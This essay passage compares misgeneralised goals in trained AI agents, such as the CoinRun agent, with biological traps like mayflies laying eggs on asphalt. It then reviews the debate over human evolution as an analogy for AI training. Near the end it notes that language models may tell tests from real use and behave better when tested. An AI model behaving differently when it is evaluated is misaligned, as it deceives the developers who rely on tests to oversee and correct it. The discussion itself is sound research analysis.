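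This explanation applies to more than birds because it depends on how a learner extends a rule beyond its examples. Biologists have used simple neural networks to show that such biases can arise for no adaptive reason. The imperceptibly altered photographs that Ilyas and colleagues made are a related case, since they also trigger a learned response without the object that normally goes with it.

Exaggerating a cue doesn't always strengthen the response. Young cuckoos' begging calls are a standard example of a supernormal stimulus, but in the playback experiment in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, they did not make barn swallows bring more food, and the males brought less. A network with several layers can also respond less to a cue once the cue passes some level, so researchers have to test how a particular network responds to extremes.

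### Mayflies on roads and beetles on bottles

Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, showed that asphalt reflects similar light and attracts large numbers of swarming, mating and egg-laying mayflies. They measured the polarisation with a video camera. In field tests, mayflies gathered over shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly, but not over shiny white plastic or aluminium foil.

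Horváth and Varjú (2004), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Eggs on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, reject two other explanations. They reject the idea that mayflies lay eggs on roads because they use them as landmarks for swarming, since mayflies never lay eggs on their landmarks. They also reject the idea that the roads look like water because they are wet, since mayflies lay eggs on completely dry roads too.

Bridges make the problem worse. Females of one mayfly species fly upstream before laying their eggs, and *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a bridge can divert them onto the road. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* reports that lamps added to the effect on one bridge, because their light becomes polarised when it reflects off the asphalt. The females drop onto the road, release their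 eggs and die, as they would on the river.

In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with short brown beer bottles. The researchers put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and each stayed on until it was removed. Females of the species are large, brown and shiny, with small dimples on their wing covers, and the bottles had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light in much the same way. The evidence for the beetles' cue is much weaker than the evidence for the mayflies', because this was a brief observation of few animals and didn't separate the effects of colour, shine and texture.

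### Whether CoinRun is an ecological trap

Biologists call a setting an ecological trap if a once reliable cue leads an animal to prefer what harms it. In the account Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues set out in 2002, a sudden change breaks the link between a cue and what it used to indicate, and animals that still rely on the cue make choices that reduce their survival or reproduction. The researchers use "ecological trap" only for choices of habitat. They use "evolutionary trap" for the broader category, which includes the beetles' choice of mates.

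Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto proposed stricter criteria for identifying an ecological trap in 2006. An animal in a poor habitat is not necessarily in a trap, because it may have found nowhere better, or stronger rivals may have driven it there. They require evidence that animals like the poor habitat at least as much as a better one, and that they survive or reproduce less well in it.

The CoinRun agent meets the requirement about preference. It could have stopped at the coin in the middle of a level, but it usually ran on to the end. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were still slightly attracted to the coin, but Robertson and Hutto don't require every animal to make the wrong choice every time.

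The requirement that outcomes differ is easier to check in CoinRun than in the wild, because the reward measures the outcome directly, whereas biologists have to estimate reproductive success from things like the number of surviving chicks. The agent prefers the option that earns less reward.

It is less clear that the agent meets Schlaepfer and colleagues' requirement of a once reliable cue. The end of the level reliably marked the coin's location in training, and the change was sudden. But when researchers made the final wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right, so it may not have been steering towards anything it could see. In that respect it is more like a magnetic bacterium that swims north in the wrong hemisphere than a mayfly drawn to a shiny road.

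CoinRun is therefore close to an ecological trap, and the criteria for a trap help distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a breakdown. An animal that can't find good habitat is not in a trap, just as an agent that breaks down hasn't misgeneralised its goal. For example, the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down would not meet the preference criterion.

Calling CoinRun an ecological trap doesn't explain what the agent learned. Much of the theory of traps concerns populations, which shrink as animals move into the bad habitat and die or fail to breed. When a network with fixed weights scores badly, nothing comparable happens unless its developers act. Developers can also change either the network or its environment, while conservationists usually have to change the road because they can't change the mayfly.

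### Why a well-adapted animal can still be caught

A trap need not reveal a flaw in the animal. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model an animal that must decide whether a disturbance is a predator. The strength of the disturbance varies at random around 0 if no predator is present and around $y$ if one is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The animal flees if the strength exceeds a threshold $t$. Let $\gamma$ be the cost of fleeing needlessly divided by the cost of missing a predator, with each cost weighted by how often the situation arises. The best threshold is then

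$$t = \frac{y}{2} + \frac{\ln \gamma}{y}.$$

If $y = 2$ and the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1, and the animal misses 16% of predators and flees from 16% of harmless disturbances. If missing a predator is ten times as harmful as fleeing needlessly, the threshold falls to −0.15. The animal then misses under 2% of predators but flees from 56% of harmless disturbances. Turner and colleagues conclude that selection can favour biases like this even in animals with good senses.

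On an island without predators, the same animal would still flee from 56% of disturbances, although it would gain nothing by fleeing. The formula applies equally to a medical classifier whose developers chose its threshold in a hospital where a disease was common. Both selection and training can produce a threshold that is wrong for a new environment because it was set for the old one.

### Responses that selection never tested

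A reaction norm describes how one set of genes produces different results in different environments. Suppose two varieties of a plant both grow 20 cm tall at 15°C and 30 cm at 25°C. In a valley that only has those temperatures, selection can't favour either variety for its height. At 35°C, one might grow to 40 cm and the other to 20 cm. The genetic difference was already present, but it had no effect on height at the lower temperatures.

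The reason is simple to write down. If environment $e$ occurs with frequency $f(e)$, and a plant with reaction norm $g$ has the height $g(e)$ and the fitness $w(g(e), e)$ there, its average fitness is

$$W(g) = \sum_e f(e)\, w(g(e), e).$$

An environment that never occurs has $f(e) = 0$, so the response to it drops out of the sum. The average error that training minimises has the same form, with inputs in place of environments:

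$$L(\theta) = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\, \ell(f_\theta(x), x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its output, and $\ell$ for the size of its error. Inputs that never occur in training contribute nothing, so training doesn't directly correct the network's responses to them.

Selection or training in familiar conditions indirectly shapes responses to new ones, because the same genes act at many temperatures and the same weights process many inputs. The responses to new conditions are therefore not random, and this indirect effect is why networks generalise at all. But the formulas show that neither selection nor training tests whether those responses are any good.

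Conrad Waddington demonstrated hidden genetic variation in fruit flies in 1953. He briefly heated pupae, and some of the adults lacked a small wing vein that normal flies have. He then bred from the affected flies for many generations, until some of their descendants lacked the vein even without the heat. Most of the genetic differences responsible were present at the start, but nearly all the flies had looked alike under ordinary conditions.

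Trained networks vary in the same hidden way. Changing only the random seed changed the untested preferences of the agents trained on yellow lines and of Ritter and colleagues' image classifiers. The biological comparison explains this variation as well as illustrating it, because biologists have worked out what follows when selection covers only some conditions, and their reasoning doesn't depend on genes.

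Hidden variation can save a biological population in a new situation, because a few individuals may happen to respond well and leave more offspring. This usually doesn't carry over to deployed networks, because developers release many copies of one network. If that network responds badly to a new situation, all the copies do, and no better variant is already in use to replace them. Training several networks with different random seeds would restore some variety, but it would help only if someone compared the networks in situations where they behave differently.

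### How learning and plasticity rescue animals

Animals can often adjust within a lifetime. Ross-Smith's gull chicks pecked at many kinds of object at first, but experience quickly changed their responses. An inherited bias towards red rods does little harm if a chick soon learns what its parents look like.

Animals can learn to avoid a deadly mistake by first making a harmless version of it. Cane toads, which people brought to Australia, poison the native predators that eat them. In 2010 Stephanie O'Donnell and colleagues reported that they had fed northern quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials, small dead toads laced with a chemical that causes nausea, and then released the quolls into the wild. The trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones. This training is much like adding levels that reveal an agent's mistake while it is still being trained.

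Other adjustments need no learning. Great tits breed earlier in warm springs, when the caterpillars they feed to their young also appear earlier. At Wytham, near Oxford, Anne Charmantier and colleagues found in 2008 that this flexibility had let the birds keep pace with several decades of warming. But in the 1990s, Marcel Visser and colleagues found that a Dutch population had not started laying earlier, even though the caterpillars were peaking earlier. This kind of flexibility helps an animal only while the cue it responds to still predicts the conditions it needs to match, such as the timing of the caterpillars' peak.

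A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road can't learn from the mistake. According to Science News, adults live for 24 to 48 hours, and a female dies as she releases her eggs. Eggs that dry out on the road produce no offspring that might choose better. Selection could still favour females that avoid roads for some other reason, but only over many generations.

Learning helps an animal recover from a mistake if the animal survives it, can detect it and has time to act differently. The same conditions help explain when continued learning helps a trained system recover. The agent with the bad guide had the feedback it needed but hadn't learned to use it, and the tree-chopping agent learned to hold back too late to save most of its trees. A language model with fixed weights can adjust to a correction within a conversation, but the correction normally doesn't carry over to the next one.

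### Human evolution as a model of training

The most disputed comparison treats human evolution as a training run. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that natural selection favoured genes for their inclusive fitness, which counts the copies a person passes on through their own children and through relatives they help. Yet people don't try to maximise it. They want food, sex, affection and other things that used to go along with it. Once they understood enough to invent contraception, they used it to have sex without having children.

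Yudkowsky concludes from human evolution that training hard on an exact objective need not produce a system that represents or pursues that objective. Soares adds that human abilities held up far better in new circumstances than the match between human behaviour and genetic fitness. He expects something similar when AI systems become much more capable, and calls it the "sharp left turn".

The human example is enough to show that a selection process can produce a highly capable creature that doesn't pursue what the process favoured. But a single example is almost no help in estimating how often this will happen in networks. CoinRun and the maze games are more direct evidence of that.

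### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks learning within a lifetime is a much closer parallel to training than evolution is. In his view, evolution shaped the brain's reward system, and each person then learns from the rewards it delivers. People like ice cream because they ate it, found it rewarding and became more likely to eat it again, which is how reinforcement learning normally works.

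He adds that each modern person learns from scratch in the modern environment. Nobody trained a person in ancient Africa and then deployed that person in a modern city. The ice cream example therefore compares two systems that learned different things from different experiences, rather than showing one trained system behaving differently in a new setting. An AI system that went wrong the way people do with ice cream would misbehave during training and earn reward for it, and its developers could notice.

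Pope also objects to treating reward as a goal that training tries to instil. A basic algorithm for reinforcement learning changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $G$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the general size of the steps. Doubling $G$ doubles the change, so the reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action. Nothing in the formula tells the network what the reward was for. Pope says that the mouse that runs to the empty corner of its maze is therefore being consistent, because it is repeating what training reinforced.

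He is right about ice cream, so it is a poor parallel to CoinRun, where the weights were fixed before the test. His account of the mouse is less helpful, because we can't tell from the record of reinforced actions whether the mouse will keep seeking the corner or the cheese.

Others reply that a deployed language model also has two timescales. Long training shapes how the model interprets text, and the model then adapts to what it reads in a particular conversation. They compare the training to evolution and the conversation to a lifetime. This preserves part of the biological comparison, but it also shows that the comparison depends heavily on which stages are matched.

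### Sotala's reply

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. He imagines breeding moths for light-coloured wings. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene for light wings, 48 have one light gene and one dark, and 16 have two dark genes. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each moth kept passes on 100 copies of its genes.

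The light gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark gene from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. In nature, the favoured trait also changes. English peppered moths became darker when soot blackened their surroundings and lighter when the air became cleaner, and "selection for fitness" describes both changes equally well.

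Sotala concludes that people haven't abandoned what they were selected for. Selection gave them many desires, including a desire for children, and a way of weighing these desires that depends on circumstances. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people had children or wanted them. He suggests that if a mixture of desires has lasted this well, an AI system trained consistently for one thing might keep to it even better.

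Critics answer that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and demanding for the mother. They also say that old desires can produce very new behaviour. For example, people have always feared disease but only recently became able to eradicate one. Sotala accepts that the same desires may have different consequences in a new environment, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history shows the behaviour of capable systems will change abruptly and catastrophically.

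His point about fitness is sound, and it undermines any argument that treats evolution as a designer with one fixed aim. But the hopeful conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because CoinRun's reward was just as consistent and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

### Byrnes's assessment

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Pope that evolution is the wrong process to compare with training. He compares the human genome to the program that a developer writes, and a human lifetime to the training run. But he thinks a version of the warning still applies. He imagines a designer who built people 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives such as hunger and curiosity, tested them in Africa and then left. If the designer came back today, they would find people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress their hunger.

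Byrnes thinks humans are unusual in having caused most of this change themselves. They generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without limit, which keeps giving them new options and new ways of thinking. An AI system that could do the same would create its own distribution shift, and its developers couldn't have tested it in the new conditions beforehand.

Byrnes also gives the optimists' best argument, which is that it's usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. An AI system that learned human preferences might therefore apply them to technologies that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that the motivation to follow those preferences would survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world. He considers human supervision and better engineering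 of motives worth pursuing, but neither reassures him. He leans towards pessimism without claiming certainty.

Writing in early 2025, he thought public models lacked this open-ended kind of learning. AI has since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. In mathematics, however, software can check which ideas are correct, so these proofs don't settle how well AI systems select ideas in fields without such a check.

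His assessment seems the fairest of the four. He replaces a claim about evolution's aim with the question of whether AI systems keep the same motives as they learn and gain new options, which researchers can study. The human example illustrates this question vividly, but researchers can't use it to determine the answer for AI systems.

### Four differences from natural selection

Natural selection acts on genes, and a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. The genome can only set up drives and ways of learning, and experience shapes the rest. Training adjusts a network's connections directly. Each lifetime also provides selection with very little information, roughly how many descendants an animal leaves, whereas each training step calculates a separate correction for every weight. Training therefore shapes behaviour much more precisely, but only on the inputs it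 includes. The CoinRun agent's training was precise in this sense but still didn't determine which goal the agent learned.

Designers can also choose data and feedback directly, as Murray and colleagues did to reduce the false denials about inventions. Evolution can't make such choices, so ancestral mayflies could not have been exposed to roads in advance. This ability to choose is the best reason to expect better results than evolution's, but it helps only with differences between training and deployment that designers think of or find through a search, and that they can label correctly.

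Systems also differ in whether they can represent their own situation. A mayfly has no concept of a road or of natural selection. People understand natural selection but mostly go on wanting what they wanted before, so knowing what a process favoured doesn't make a creature adopt it as a goal. Language models have read about how developers train and test them, and many can tell a test from real use to some degree. They may therefore behave better when they are being tested, a problem biologists don't have when they study mayflies.

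A species may need many generations to escape an evolutionary trap, while developers can withdraw or retrain a model as soon as they notice a fault. Until then, every copy of the model repeats the fault. The correction may also be incomplete. In one case, training on good data removed a model's misalignment on ordinary questions but not on questions about the sea.

### Explanation or illustration

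Ideas about animal perception carry over to trained systems mainly as ways of describing them. The frog and the magnetic bacterium show that we can't call a response an error without saying what the response is for, and the lens model applies to any judge that relies on cues. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is a stronger claim, that constraints determine what networks represent, and evidence from animals can't establish it.

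| Comparison | What carries over | What doesn't | Evidence from trained systems | Explanation or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernormal stimuli | A learned response can be strongest outside the range of its examples | The details of birds' senses, and any rule that more is always stronger | Imperceptibly altered photographs that networks misclassify | Explanation for simple learned rules, otherwise illustration |
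| Ecological traps | The test for a competent preference for the worse option | Deaths and shrinking populations | CoinRun, which meets the criteria except perhaps for a visible cue | Illustration, with useful criteria |
| Biased thresholds | The best threshold depends on costs and frequencies that can change | Fitness as the measure of cost | Not tested directly in the experiments on goals; the formula applies to any classifier of this kind | Explanation |
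| Reaction norms and hidden variation | Nothing directly corrects responses to conditions that never occur | Rescue by individuals that happen to respond well | Agents and image classifiers whose preferences vary with the random seed | Explanation |
| Rescue by learning | Feedback must arrive in time, and the learner must be able to use it | Continuous learning, if the weights are fixed | The agent with the bad guide and the tree-chopping agent | Partial explanation |
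| Human evolution | A selection process can produce a capable creature that doesn't pursue what the process favoured | Any estimate of how often this happens or how bad it will be | CoinRun and the maze games, where the reward was consistent and agents still learned proxies | Illustration |
| Tick, frog and magnetic bacterium | Whether a response is an error depends on its function and surroundings | Natural selection as the source of the function | The pneumonia network, whose errors depend on what people use it for | Illustration |
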